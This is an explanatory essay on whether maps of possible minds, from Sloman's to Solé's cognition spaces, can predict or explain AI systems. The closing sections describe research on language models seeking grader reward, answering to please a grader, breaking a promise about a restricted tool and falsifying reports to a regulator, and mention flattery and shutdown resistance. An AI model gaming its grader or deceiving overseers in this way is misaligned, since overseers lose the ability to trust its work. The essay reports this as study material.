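# Whether maps of the space of possible minds predict or explain AI systems

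## What a map of possible minds is and how it could be tested

A map of minds places minds or AI systems along a few dimensions, such as agency or intelligence, so that people can compare a human, an octopus and a chatbot on the same terms. Philosophers and AI researchers have drawn such maps for at least four decades. Some use them only as pictures that help people think, while others expect to use a system's place on the map to predict what it will do, or even to explain why it does it. People disagree about whether any map meets that expectation.

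Suppose an invented map places a crow, a chess program and a shop's customer-service chatbot on two axes, or dimensions: breadth and self-direction. Each axis needs a placement rule, the procedure that gives a system its position on that axis. For breadth, the mapmaker sets each system 50 small problems, in whatever form it can take in, and counts how many it solves. For self-direction, the mapmaker times how many minutes the system keeps working towards a goal after its last instruction or reward. The crow solves 12 problems and keeps working for 40 minutes, the chess program solves 1 and works for 5, and the chatbot solves 30 and works for 1. Each pair of numbers is a position on the map. The chatbot is ahead of the crow on breadth but far behind it on self-direction, and a single ranking from "less mind" to "more mind" could not show both.

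### Four jobs for a map

The drawing alone doesn't determine what a map of possible minds is for. People have given such maps four purposes: to guide thinking, sort cases, measure, and predict or explain what systems do.

The least demanding use of a map is to orient thought. The phrase "the space of possible minds" goes back to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Shanahan (2018) uses it in *The Space of Possible Minds* to ask how consciousness might be spread through that space, and whether a machine could be aware of its surroundings yet incapable of suffering. These questions are useful even without a unit of measurement. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a map on which a tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and the huge remainder is minds in general. This map helps correct the habit of treating human minds as typical. The "cognition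 spaces" of Ricard Solé and colleagues also serve mainly to orient thought.

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), which quotes Yudkowsky's description, sorts minds by origin (copied from an existing mind, evolved, or designed), initial knowledge, ability and goals. Such a classification can be tidy or muddled, but it doesn't predict anything until someone adds a claim about what the minds in a category have in common.

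Measuring minds on a map requires rules for placing them there. Yampolskiy also quotes Ivan Havel, who imagined an "intelligence space" with one axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes would have a proper scale, some only an order from weaker to stronger, and some just a yes or a no. Havel's plan doesn't include the measurements themselves, which researchers who build general ability scales for AI are trying to supply.

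Prediction and explanation are the most demanding uses of a map of possible minds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses a map this way in an essay, where he infers how a system will behave from how it came about.

### What makes a map testable

The invented map can't forecast anything without a claim attached to it. Suppose its maker says that more self-directed systems more often carry on after someone tells them to stop. A test could count against this claim if three conditions hold.

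1. The placement rule does not use the behaviour to be forecast. If the mapmaker had counted ignored stop signals when scoring self-direction, the forecast would come true by construction. The score also has to exist in time. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the example of wine: the barrel may help to explain its quality afterwards, but is no use to a forecaster while the grapes are still on the vine.
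2. The mapmaker states the link from position to behaviour precisely enough to be wrong. "A system that scores 20 minutes will ignore three stop signals in ten" qualifies. "Self-directed systems are harder to control" does not.
3. The forecast beats a simpler one on a held-out test, which is a test on cases that nobody used to build the map or fit the forecast.

The simpler forecast is easy to forget. Suppose a warehouse robot arrives, and from its position the mapmaker expects it to ignore six stop signals in ten. The plain average of the earlier systems is three in ten. The robot ignores four. The map pointed in the right direction and still did worse than a forecaster who had never seen it. (One robot settles very little, of course; the comparison needs many systems.)

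Researchers often skip this step. Shmueli reports that a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims. Only seven of those did proper predictive modelling or testing. The rest give little idea of how their models would perform on new cases, because a model nearly always performs better on the data used to build it.

### A classification that predicted

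The periodic table is a classification that passed a test of this kind. In *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871), the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the sixty-odd known elements in rows by atomic weight, so that elements with similar chemistry fell into the same group. He could then infer an element's properties from those of its four neighbours, two in the same row and two in the same group. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri, in *The periodic table and the turn to practice*, recounts how Mendeleev illustrated the method with selenium. The average atomic weight of its four neighbours is 79, and the measured value for selenium at the time was 78.

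Mendeleev then did the same for gaps. One lay below silicon, and he called the missing element eka-silicon. In 1886 Clemens Winkler, puzzled because his analyses of a silver ore kept coming out about six per cent wrong, isolated a new element and named it germanium. Scientific American's *Germanium* set the forecast and the finding side by side:

| Property | Forecast for eka-silicon | Found for germanium |
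|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | about 72 | 72.28 and 72.32, by two methods |
| Density | 5.5 | 5.469 |
| Atomic volume | about 13 | 13.25 |
| Density of the oxide | 4.7 | 4.703 |
| Boiling point of the chloride | near 100 °C, probably lower | 86 °C |

Some of Mendeleev's predictions were wrong. He expected the element to occur in minerals containing titanium and niobium, but it was found in a silver ore. He also expected alkalis to attack it easily, but a concentrated solution of potassium hydroxide had no effect. His prediction of the atomic weight is less impressive than it looks, because averaging the weights of silicon (28) and tin (118), the elements above and below the gap, gives 73, and John Newlands had already published that figure from his own table. The strength of Mendeleev's forecast was its range, since he also predicted the element's density, oxide and chloride from the same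 gap.

Accounts of Mendeleev's predictions usually leave out the failures. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, count at least 65 versions of his table and judge that many of his predictions, perhaps a majority, were unsuccessful. He calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for "newtonium", an element lighter than hydrogen that does not exist. He also predicted that gallium's melting point would fall between those of aluminium and indium, but it is about 30 °C, lower than either. Scoring a map of minds only on its best-remembered successes would repeat the mistake of ignoring failures, so the full list of forecasts has to be on record before the results come in.

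On Scerri and Worrall's view, a held-out case is one that was not used to build the theory, even if it was already known. The chemist who discovered gallium did not know of Mendeleev's forecast, and could just as easily have found the element a few years before the periodic table existed. They argue that the discovery would have supported the table equally well then, as long as Mendeleev had not needed the facts about gallium to draw it up. A mapmaker could therefore test a map of minds on old AI systems, but only on those whose behaviour was not used to choose the axes.

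The history of the periodic table bears on maps of minds because Mendeleev's predictions came from a law he saw in the table rather than from its layout. The German chemist Lothar Meyer had essentially the same table, but he treated the regularity behind it as a working hypothesis and drew few predictions from it. Mendeleev took the regularity for a law of nature and used it to make predictions.

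### Why explanation asks for more

Mendeleev predicted germanium without knowing why the elements' properties repeat. Scerri holds that the periodic table explains only weakly, if at all, because it gives no mechanism or cause; better explanations came later, from atomic structure and quantum mechanics. Shmueli makes the same distinction between prediction and explanation for statistics in general, using "explain" to mean testing a causal claim and "predict" to mean getting new observations right by any means.

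A barometer predicts storms well but does not explain them. Moving its needle by hand does not bring on a storm, because air pressure drives both the needle and the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to introduce a family of theories, including James Woodward's, built on the idea that changing a cause in the right way should change its effect. The change must reach the effect only through the supposed cause. If patients recover because being given a pill cheers them up, their recovery does not show that the drug in the pill works.

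This standard is hard to meet for the invented map. To show that self-direction makes a system ignore stop signals, an experimenter would have to raise the chatbot's self-direction, change nothing else, and see whether it ignores more stop signals. If the experimenter does this by retraining the chatbot on records of long, stubborn work, and some of those records show a worker ignoring a stop signal, the chatbot may have learned the behavior directly from them. In that case, the self-direction axis would not explain it.

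It would be natural to think that a map with the true causes on its axes must at least forecast best. It need not. Shmueli breaks down the expected squared error of a forecast for a new case as follows:

expected squared error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

The variance of the outcome is noise that no forecaster can remove. Bias is the error from using the wrong model. The variance of the estimate comes from fitting the model to a limited sample, and it tends to grow with the number of quantities to be estimated. A map with ten true axes, fitted to fifteen AI systems, could easily forecast less accurately than a crude map with two. Similarly, in Netflix's contest to improve its forecasts of film ratings, one of the winning teams found that facts about the films, such as actors and director, explained some of what viewers did but did not make a well-tuned model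 more accurate. Whether a map forecasts well and whether it explains well therefore need separate evidence.

### Whether an axis measures what its name promises

The self-direction axis places systems by how many minutes they work. The same chess program would work for longer on a slower computer, so it would move up the axis without being any more self-directed. Testing the map's forecasts might not expose this fault.

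Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that nobody observes directly but that is supposed to show in test performance. No single criterion can validate a test of a construct. The evidence has to come from a nomological network, a set of stated relations that link the construct to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe.

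They illustrate this with an imaginary test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, so the investigator checks what else the scores correlate with. They correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly people think under painful electric shock (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. The equivalent for self-direction would be to check that scores rise with other signs of pursuing a goal, such as finding a way round an obstacle, and do not change when only the hardware changes.

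Cronbach and Meehl accept that a concept can start out vague. Temperature started as the feeling that some things are hotter than others. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with that feeling. The readings then proved more regular than the feeling, and physicists eventually explained both. An axis like agency could start from rough judgement and improve in the same way. But people who mean different things by "agency" cannot validate a test of it together, because evidence that convinces one of them may count against the test for another.

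Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers do what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI systems raise a further problem because a test that works well on people may fail on another kind of subject, as Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. A dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read. Burden also distinguishes performance, the score on a particular test, from capability, the underlying property that produces the score. For example, an 80 per cent success rate on a set of mazes is a measure of performance and means little if the mazes were easy, whereas the largest maze a system can reliably solve describes its capability.

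### Language models and the cloud of points

Much of the argument about maps now concerns language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings, often many billions of them, to make the real continuation slightly more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts. This gives the model its usual manner and rules, such as politeness and a refusal to help with certain crimes. A placement rule has to specify which stage it applies to, because two companies could start from the same text-trained model and end up with chatbots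 that behave quite differently.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the model can record all of these numbers. They can also alter them partway through and see how the output changes, which is the kind of experiment, at least in principle, that a causal claim requires.

A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three is a point in a room. A list of five thousand is a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. Recording one list for each of a thousand different texts given to the model produces a cloud of a thousand points. If the cloud were three-dimensional and shaped like a flattened loaf of bread, the points would differ most along the loaf's length, and that direction is the first principal component. (In symbols, it is the direction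 *w*, of length one, for which the variance of *w·x* across the points *x* is greatest.) Ignoring length, the points would differ most across the loaf's width, which is the second component, and the third is its thickness. If the loaf is thin enough, a point's positions along the length and width describe it almost as well as all three numbers.

If a few components capture most of the variation among thousands of activations, a mapmaker can use them as axes instead of choosing axes by hand. The components still depend on which texts were chosen, and other texts might have given different ones. The method also doesn't name the directions it finds. Calling one "agency" is an interpretation, and needs the same support as the name of any psychological test. Cronbach and Meehl discussed this problem in factor analysis, a related method that accounts for correlations among test scores by a few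 unobserved variables. They warned that anyone who takes such variables for "real dimensions" assumes a substantial burden of proof. The more modest alternative was to treat them as "a working reference frame", placed wherever it supports the most inferences.

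## The view that maps drawn by judgement guide thought

Most maps of minds place humans, animals and machines by informed judgement rather than by a rule. Their makers defend the maps as aids to thinking. The case for this approach goes back to Sloman's *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). Sloman wanted people to stop asking whether a given thing has a mind.

In *The Book of Minds*, Ball (2022) quotes at length Sloman's argument that it makes no sense to look for "one major boundary between things with and without minds" among systems that differ in so many ways. Adults differ from infants, and people in one culture differ from people in another. Humans differ from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and all of these differ from machines. Even two identical computers behave differently if they run different programs. Thermostats and engine speed controllers, which few people would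 call minds, are at the simple end, followed by bacteria and amoebae, which respond and adapt.

We learn about a thermostat by listing what it can do, not by ruling that it has no mind or a very small one. It registers one quantity, compares it with a setting and switches a heater on or off, and it keeps no record of past readings. Similar lists for an amoeba, a dog and a chess program would show where they agree and where they differ, and people who define "mind" differently could still agree on most of the entries.

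Sloman also rejected the idea of a smooth scale from less mind to more, writing that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He expected it to contain many breaks. For example, making a thermostat more accurate never gives it a memory of yesterday's temperatures, because a memory requires a new part.

Yampolskiy summarises the plan's two stages. Researchers would first survey what different minds can do, including things that happen out of sight, such as recognising a face. They would then explain the survey by studying virtual machines, or machines made of running software. A chess program is one, with a board, pieces and rules that stay the same whichever chip it runs on. The map only had to lay out what needed explaining, and the mechanisms would explain it. Sloman's later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, adds a study of what Sloman calls the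 niche of each sort of mind, meaning the requirements it meets.

Two systems can be alike or different in countless ways, and a map shows only two or three of them. Objecting to yes-or-no questions doesn't give us a rule for choosing which ones to show.

### Three axes from eighty-eight dichotomies

One way to pick axes is to use the contrasts that specialists already argue about. In *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, Rosenbloom (2026) does this for the technologies used to build AI systems and models of human thought. Rosenbloom collected 88 dichotomies, sorted them into three sets, and reduced each set to a single core contrast.

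The first set has 31 distinctions, including memory for skills versus memory for facts. Its core is asymmetric versus symmetric. An asymmetric technology runs only from input to output, while a symmetric one fills in whichever part of a pattern is missing. The second set has 32, including the psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and its core is uncontrolled versus controlled. The core of the last 25 is metadata versus data. Metadata here means numbers about things, such as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, and data means the things themselves, such as the symbols in a rule.

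Three two-way contrasts make a cube with eight corners. The distance between two technologies is the number of contrasts on which they differ.

| Technology | First contrast | Second contrast | Third contrast | Steps from a feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward neural network | asymmetric | uncontrolled | metadata | 0 |
| Rules in Soar | asymmetric | uncontrolled | data | 1 |
| Boltzmann machine | symmetric | uncontrolled | metadata | 1 |
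| Decision tree | asymmetric | controlled | data | 2 |
| Planning | symmetric | controlled | data | 3 |

Soar is a long-running software architecture for modelling thought, and its rules are made of symbols. Researchers have usually treated symbolic rules and neural networks as quite different. On Rosenbloom's cube, the rules are one step from a feedforward network and two steps from planning, although planning also works on symbols. That placement can prompt a researcher to re-examine what the rules and the network have in common, which is how defenders of maps drawn by judgement think the maps are useful.

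Rosenbloom also uses the cube to compare whole systems. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games such as chess and Go, looks nothing like the Common Model of Cognition, a summary of what researchers agree a humanlike mind needs. But both cover the asymmetric half of the cube, which Rosenbloom takes to be essential for any system that acts in the world. They differ in the symmetric half, where AlphaZero has a search procedure and the Common Model has a memory for facts. Rosenbloom attributes this difference to board games, which require looking ahead but little general knowledge of the world.

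Counting differences between yes-or-no features is a respectable way to measure distance. In *Morphospace Approaches to Evolution*, a review of how biologists map the forms of organisms, Gerber notes that discrete features yield a true distance, provided none is missing. But the count treats every contrast as equally important, and it depends on how someone sorted the original 88. Suppose another analyst split the third contrast into two, one for whether a technology attaches numbers to things and one for whether it combines symbols into larger expressions. Soar's rules would then differ from a neural network on two counts and from planning on two counts, so the surprising result would disappear.

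It is also hard to say what would count against the cube. Rosenbloom has found no technology that does not fit, but a technology may be split into parts that go in different corners, or may spread over half the cube without being split. Reasoning by analogy, for example, is split into finding a similar case, which is symmetric, and carrying its lessons over, which is asymmetric. Rosenbloom acknowledges this kind of limit, calling the overall method "relatively weak" and intending it for problems where nobody yet has a stronger one.

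### A space that is meant to explain

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) claim more for their maps in *Cognition spaces*. They start from the long failure to agree on a definition of life. Some biologists stopped looking for one and instead placed many living and non-living cases in a space with a few axes, to see where the cases cluster and which regions are empty. They say such a space "does not merely catalog diversity, but helps explain it". They propose to treat cognition the same way, and draw three spaces.

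The first map covers things without a nervous system, such as bacteria, slime moulds and xenobots (small living machines that researchers build from animal cells). Its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The second covers animals, robots, software and groups of any of these. Its axes are agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions between agents. The third covers people paired with AI systems.

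AI systems fall mainly in one part of the second space, high in computational complexity and low in agency. Living things, from minimal organisms to humans, spread along the whole agency axis. Solé and colleagues shade a large gap between the two groups and explain it through their definition of agency, which is a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its surroundings so that it continues to exist as an organised whole. An organism must act to stay alive, whereas people can copy, pause, reset or restart a program without any loss to it. A program's goals also come from outside, and it usually suffers nothing irreversible if it fails. Solé and colleagues do find early artificial steps towards agency, such as W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, a device that reorganised itself at random whenever it left a safe range.

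This difference between organisms and programs is real, and the map shows it well, but the gap follows from defining agency as self-maintenance rather than from plotting the systems. Under that definition, systems that others maintain will score low whatever else they do. A program that ran someone's household for a year without instructions would still be near the bottom of the axis. Many people use "agency" to mean that kind of independence, and on their axis the gap might be much smaller.

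### The formula for agency

Solé and colleagues also give agency a mathematical form, which could in principle turn the axis into a measurement. It has three ingredients. The viability *V*(*x*, *E*) is a number for how far a system in state *x*, in an environment in state *E*, is from falling apart. The policy *π* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Adding up viability over a period of length *T*, and averaging over what might happen, gives

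*J*(*π*) = expected value of ∫₀ᵀ *V*(*x*(*t*), *E*(*t*)) d*t*

Agency is then the sensitivity of this total to the policy:

𝒜 = |∂*J*/∂*π*|

Suppose viability runs from 0 to 10 and the period is ten hours. A mouse that keeps to cover averages 8, for a total of 80. If it wandered in the open, it would average 3, for a total of 30. Its behaviour greatly affects its survival, so its agency is high. A chess program on a properly maintained computer stays at 10 whether it plays well or badly, so its total is always 100 and its agency is zero.

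Those figures are invented. Solé and colleagues do not calculate 𝒜 for any organism or machine. They chose the positions on their agency axis by judgement, and the formula shows what a rule for choosing them might look like.

The definition of agency would need a good deal of work before it could place any system on a map. Someone would have to choose a viability function for each system, and the functions for a mouse and a chess program share no obvious unit. The result would also depend on the period chosen. A language model's answers hardly affect whether it still exists in an hour, but over a year a company may withdraw a model that its customers dislike. Using a slope also causes a problem. Suppose a lizard's policy is just the temperature at which it basks. A lizard at the best temperature gains nothing from a small change in either direction, so the slope is zero and the formula would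 give the best-adapted lizard no agency. Comparing the best policy with the worst might be closer to what the definition is meant to measure.

The third space has a more basic fault, because Solé and colleagues describe its axes in two ways. In their discussion, the axes are the AI system's cognitive complexity, how much control the human keeps through feedback, and the depth of the exchange between the two. The caption to their drawing replaces human control with human cognitive complexity. This change matters for one of their main concerns, the "humanbot", a person so closely tied to a chatbot that the pair amplifies its own errors or delusions. They stress that this does not require low cognitive capacity in the human, only a loss of control. On the caption's axes, a humanbot could sit at the same point as a healthy partnership between a clever person and the same chatbot.

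### When distance and direction mean something

Solé and colleagues write that the systems in their first space are positioned relative to each other and that "the space is not metric". They later call all three of their spaces non-metric.

Suppose a map with two axes places three invented systems at A (2, 2), B (3, 6) and C (7, 2.5). The usual formula for distance squares the differences along each axis, adds them and takes the square root. The distance from A to B is √(1 + 16), or about 4.1, and the distance from A to C is √(25 + 0.25), or about 5.0, so B is A's nearest neighbour. If someone halves all the numbers on the first axis, for example by counting puzzles in pairs, A moves to (1, 2), B to (1.5, 6) and C to (3.5, 2.5). The distance from A to B is then about 4.0 and the distance from A to C about 2.5, so C becomes the nearest neighbour even though none of the systems has changed.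 The same thing happens if distance is counted in steps along the axes, as Rosenbloom does, because the distance from A to B falls from 5 to 4.5 while the distance from A to C falls from 5.5 to 3.

Distance across two axes is meaningful only if we know how many steps along one equal a step along the other. A street map meets this condition because both axes are in metres. A map of minds might have solved puzzles on one axis and hours of unprompted work on the other, and nobody knows how many puzzles equal an hour. Directions also depend on the scale of each axis, so stretching one axis can reverse a claim that AI systems are "heading towards" human minds rather than insect colonies.

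If equal steps along an axis stand for equal amounts, some statements remain true after the axis is stretched. A system halfway between A and B stays halfway, straight lines stay straight, parallel lines stay parallel, and the ratio of one region's area to another's stays the same. Statisticians can also cancel the units by measuring a distance relative to the scatter of a whole population of points, but that requires a real sample of measured systems, and the answer will change with the sample.

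A space where only the order along each axis is known supports far fewer conclusions. Suppose five systems have agency scores of 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. If the scores record only the order of the systems, then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would record it equally well, so the width of the gap between 3 and 9 means nothing. The remark that the spaces are not metric therefore undercuts what Solé and colleagues say about a "large gap" in agency and about highly uneven occupation. They can still say that no artificial system ranks above a given animal in agency, if they can defend the ranking.

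### Shells: a map that generates its cases

Maps of this kind are modelled on one from palaeontology. Solé's *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual* traces the idea of a space of possible forms to the space of possible shells that David Raup published in 1966. Raup described a coiled shell with three numbers, all of which he could estimate from direct measurements. Earlier authors had needed at least four, and had trouble finding numbers that were independent of one another.

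The recipe starts with a closed curve, such as a circle, and rotates it around an axis while it grows. *W* is the factor by which the shell expands in each full turn. *D* is the distance from the axis to the inner edge of the tube, divided by the distance to its outer edge. *T* is how fast the tube slides along the axis as it turns, which determines whether the shell is a flat coil or a spire. Suitable values produce shapes resembling a snail, a clam, an ammonite (an extinct relative of squid with a coiled shell) or a brachiopod (a marine animal with two hinged shells). In *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems*, Raup (1966) used computers to draw forms that are possible in theory but do not occur in nature.

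A mapmaker can use the three numbers to work out other features of a shell, such as whether its turns overlap. In a flat coil whose outer edge is 20 millimetres from the axis, a *D* of 0.4 puts the inner edge of the tube at 8 millimetres. If *W* is 2, the outer edge was at 10 millimetres one turn earlier, so the new turn overlaps the old one by 2 millimetres. If *W* is 4, the outer edge was at 5 millimetres, which leaves a gap of 3 millimetres between the turns. In general, the turns overlap when *D* is less than 1/*W*.

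That line across the map explains why one region is empty. Raup points out that an animal with two hinged shells needs turns that do not overlap, or the hinge could not work, so clams and brachiopods have to stay on one side of the line. The explanation includes a mechanism and applies to a specific group of animals, and finding a clam with a working hinge on the other side would be evidence against it.

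Even this map does not support every claim made with it. Gerber (2017), in *The geometry of morphospaces*, shows that the space has no ordinary distances because of how Raup's parameters are defined, so the spread and spacing of shells within it may not mean anything. Biologists had used it to measure how varied the ammonites and their relatives were. Gerber built a second space from the same measurements by recording the positions of fixed points on the shell, and made the quantitative comparisons there. Raup's space is still useful for describing shells and relating their shapes to how they grow. The second space is possible because all of a shell's features can be expressed as positions in physical space, and nobody has found an equivalent for puzzles and hours.

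The shell map has needed other corrections. Raup's recipe assumes that a shell keeps its shape and grows by the same factor in every turn, and that its outside follows its inside. These assumptions failed for all 25 gastropod species (snails and their relatives) in one set. In *Geometry of coiling*, Filin (2026) is still working out which quantities belong to the shell as a whole. The spirals along an idealised shell's surface have different angles but share one rate of expansion, so only the angle depends on which spiral is measured. Researchers could keep repairing Raup's map for sixty years because it was definite enough for them to find where it was wrong.

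### What an empty region shows

Much of the explanation in *Cognition spaces* relies on the empty regions. Solé and colleagues argue that these voids reflect evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of design, rather than accident. Elsewhere they say that the voids in the first space are mostly room for systems that nobody has built yet, not impossible forms of cognition, and they describe the empty volume as "a map of constraints and opportunities".

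An empty region of a map can be read as a sign of a constraint or of an opportunity, and each reading can be right for different regions. When both are applied to the same region, any outcome confirms one of them, because staying empty supports the constraint and being filled supports the opportunity. Solé and colleagues describe a region that was filled. The part of their third space with high complexity and rich conversation was largely unoccupied for most of the history of human interaction with machines, until language models filled it. Someone who had drawn the map in 1990 would have seen the gap but could not have told from the map whether it would be filled.

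Evolution gives biologists a baseline for interpreting empty regions on a map, which AI researchers lack. Solé argues in the essay on Raup that if evolution could freely explore all possible forms over millions of years, it should fill the space more or less evenly, so a gap needs an explanation. AI has had only decades, and its engineers build what someone will pay for, so an empty region on a map of AI systems may only mean that nobody has tried to build one there. Solé and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for living machines, where the available laboratory methods strongly bias what people build.

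Explaining why a region is occupied is no easier. Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva (2002), in *Shell Geometry in Paleozoic Ammonoids*, recall Raup's finding that coiled molluscs fill only a small part of the available space. How small depends partly on the limits chosen for the cube and on whether *W* is plotted directly or as a logarithm. Raup concluded that the ammonoids, the group that includes the ammonites, did not sit where any single function was at its best. They seemed to occupy a region that kept several problems small at once. The paper's full title lists function, ancestry, external factors and luck as possible explanations.

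It is better to derive from an independent principle where the cases should fall, and then check. *Functional constraints on coiling geometry and aperture inclination in gastropods* (2012) did this for snails. It modelled a trade-off between a stable posture and the efficient construction of a shell with room for the soft body, derived the form that best balances the two, and compared it with measurements from 359 living species. The observed range was consistent with the derived optimum. The measurements also suggested that land snails are more tightly constrained than marine ones. Solé and colleagues name kinds of constraint on minds, such as energy and the accidents of history, but do not derive from any of them which region of their map should be empty.

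A further problem is that a void beside existing systems may not be the next place to fill. Solé and colleagues include in their third space plausible future systems that are "adjacent in the morphospace" to existing ones. Gerber warns that even in biology, where the axes are often measurements, closeness in form can be a poor guide to what evolution can reach. Two forms that look almost the same may need very different changes in development, and a small genetic change may produce a form that looks quite unlike its parent. Gerber suggests adding to the map a record of which changes development allows. For AI, this would be a record of which changes in training or design turn one system into another, which a map of finished systems lacks.

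### Judging a picture by its questions

Defenders of maps drawn by judgement can accept nearly all of this. Sloman never offered distances, and Rosenbloom claims little certainty. They can reply that people should judge a map by the questions it leads them to ask, not as a failed forecast. That standard is fair, and there is some record to judge the maps by.

Sloman told Ball, "My impression is that my thinking about these matters has largely been ignored," and added that real progress was too slow and risky for researchers judged on citations and funding. Ball disagrees, and reports that several leading AI researchers credit the 1984 paper with a catalytic effect. Shanahan, for example, used its central phrase as the title of a talk. But Ball also writes, nearly four decades after the paper, that "the cartography has still scarcely begun". The disciplines Sloman hoped to bring together were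 too far apart in the 1980s. Sloman wanted AI researchers to learn from squirrels, weaver birds and elephants, and complained that they relied instead on more memory, more speed and more training data, the approach that produced the systems that have since made maps of minds an active subject.

Some questions raised by the picture of a space of minds have turned out to be too easy. Yampolskiy proposed a new field, "intellectology", to study this space, and listed open problems for it. One of the field's first results is that there are infinitely many minds. In the proof, a mind with a favourite number is copied, and the copy's favourite number is raised by one. If a single different fact makes a different mind, this step can be repeated forever. The argument is sound on its own terms, but researchers can't learn anything about a particular mind from it.

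Solé and colleagues describe a stronger example, in which José Halloy and co-workers built robots that groups of living insects accepted as members. They found that even a minority of robots could shift the whole group's decision. The experiment tests a causal claim about how groups decide, but it came before the map, which places it among other hybrids of the living and the artificial. The map was published less than a year ago, so it is too early to say whether it will prompt new experiments of that quality.

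Raup's map of shell forms has the richest record of guiding research, having given palaeontologists definite questions to work on since 1966. This is weak support for maps drawn by judgement, because Raup's axes were measured and came with a procedure for generating every form on the map. Defenders can still fairly argue that a loose idea helped lead to his map. Solé notes that Raup built on D'Arcy Thompson's suggestion that many natural forms are variations on a simple model. Raup turned that idea into three numbers about fifty years after Thompson's *On Growth and Form* appeared in 1917, and he might not have looked for them without it.

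A map of minds could follow the same course if observation can answer some of its questions. Yampolskiy briefly raises one such question, which is whether close analysis of a mind's design or actions could reveal its origin.

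## The view that a system's origin tells us what to expect of it

Yampolskiy asks whether a mind's behavior could reveal its origin. In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Karpathy instead reasons from origin to behavior. He places all animals, including humans, at a single point or in a small cloud in the space of possible minds because natural selection shaped them all. He places language models elsewhere because their makers shaped them with text, scored tasks and customers' reactions. Karpathy grants that the hardware and learning methods also differ, but thinks the pressures that shaped each kind of mind are the difference that matters most in the long run.

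Karpathy's essay has no axes or distances, so most of the objections to Solé and colleagues' spaces do not apply to it. But Karpathy does claim that people with a good model of this new kind of mind will be better at predicting its features, while everyone else will go on wrongly picturing an animal. An AI system's training ends before anyone sees how it behaves in use, so a forecast based on its origin need not rely on the behaviour being forecast.

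### Four forecasts from the pressures

Karpathy's list of what shapes language models starts with text prediction, which produces a "shape shifter" able to imitate any part of its training data. The second item is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be another model or a program that runs tests on code. Karpathy expects this training to leave models with a tendency to guess what kind of task they face and what will score well. Companies also test versions of a model on many users and keep the versions that bring people back, which should produce flattery.

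Language models should have uneven abilities because they lack a pressure that animals face. An animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, so natural selection favours general competence, but a model that can't count the letter r in "strawberry" faces no comparable penalty. Karpathy never states the fourth forecast outright, but it can be inferred from the essay's two lists. The list for animals includes drives for self-preservation, power and status, and the list for language models does not.

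The essay doesn't say what would refute any of this, so the last column of the table supplies it.

| Pressure | Expected trait | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scored tasks | Working out what earns reward, and doing it | More scored training leaves the model no more sensitive to the grader's wishes |
| Selection by users' reactions | Flattery | Models selected this way flatter no more than others |
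| Narrow training, with no penalty of death | Uneven ability | Models find hard what people find hard, in about the same degree |
| No natural selection | Weak drives to survive and dominate | Models resist shutdown even when neither their training text nor their task accounts for it |

### Whether scored training teaches a model to please the grader

A model that seeks reward from its grader and one that tries to do the task well behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

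Models may distrust a claim that someone puts in front of them in this way, so the researchers planted the beliefs more deeply. They trained a model further on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks that took the claim for granted. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that some other authority prefers the longer for-loop. A second copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

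grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the other authority doesn't) − (rate of comprehensions when the other authority wants them and the grader doesn't)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 of 100 programs and the second in 30. The gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. It would be negative for a model that followed the other authority, and near zero for a model with a fixed coding style of its own.

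Højmark and colleagues used three features of coding style to measure the gap at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

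The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but then cannot finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended far more on which behaviour it thought the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

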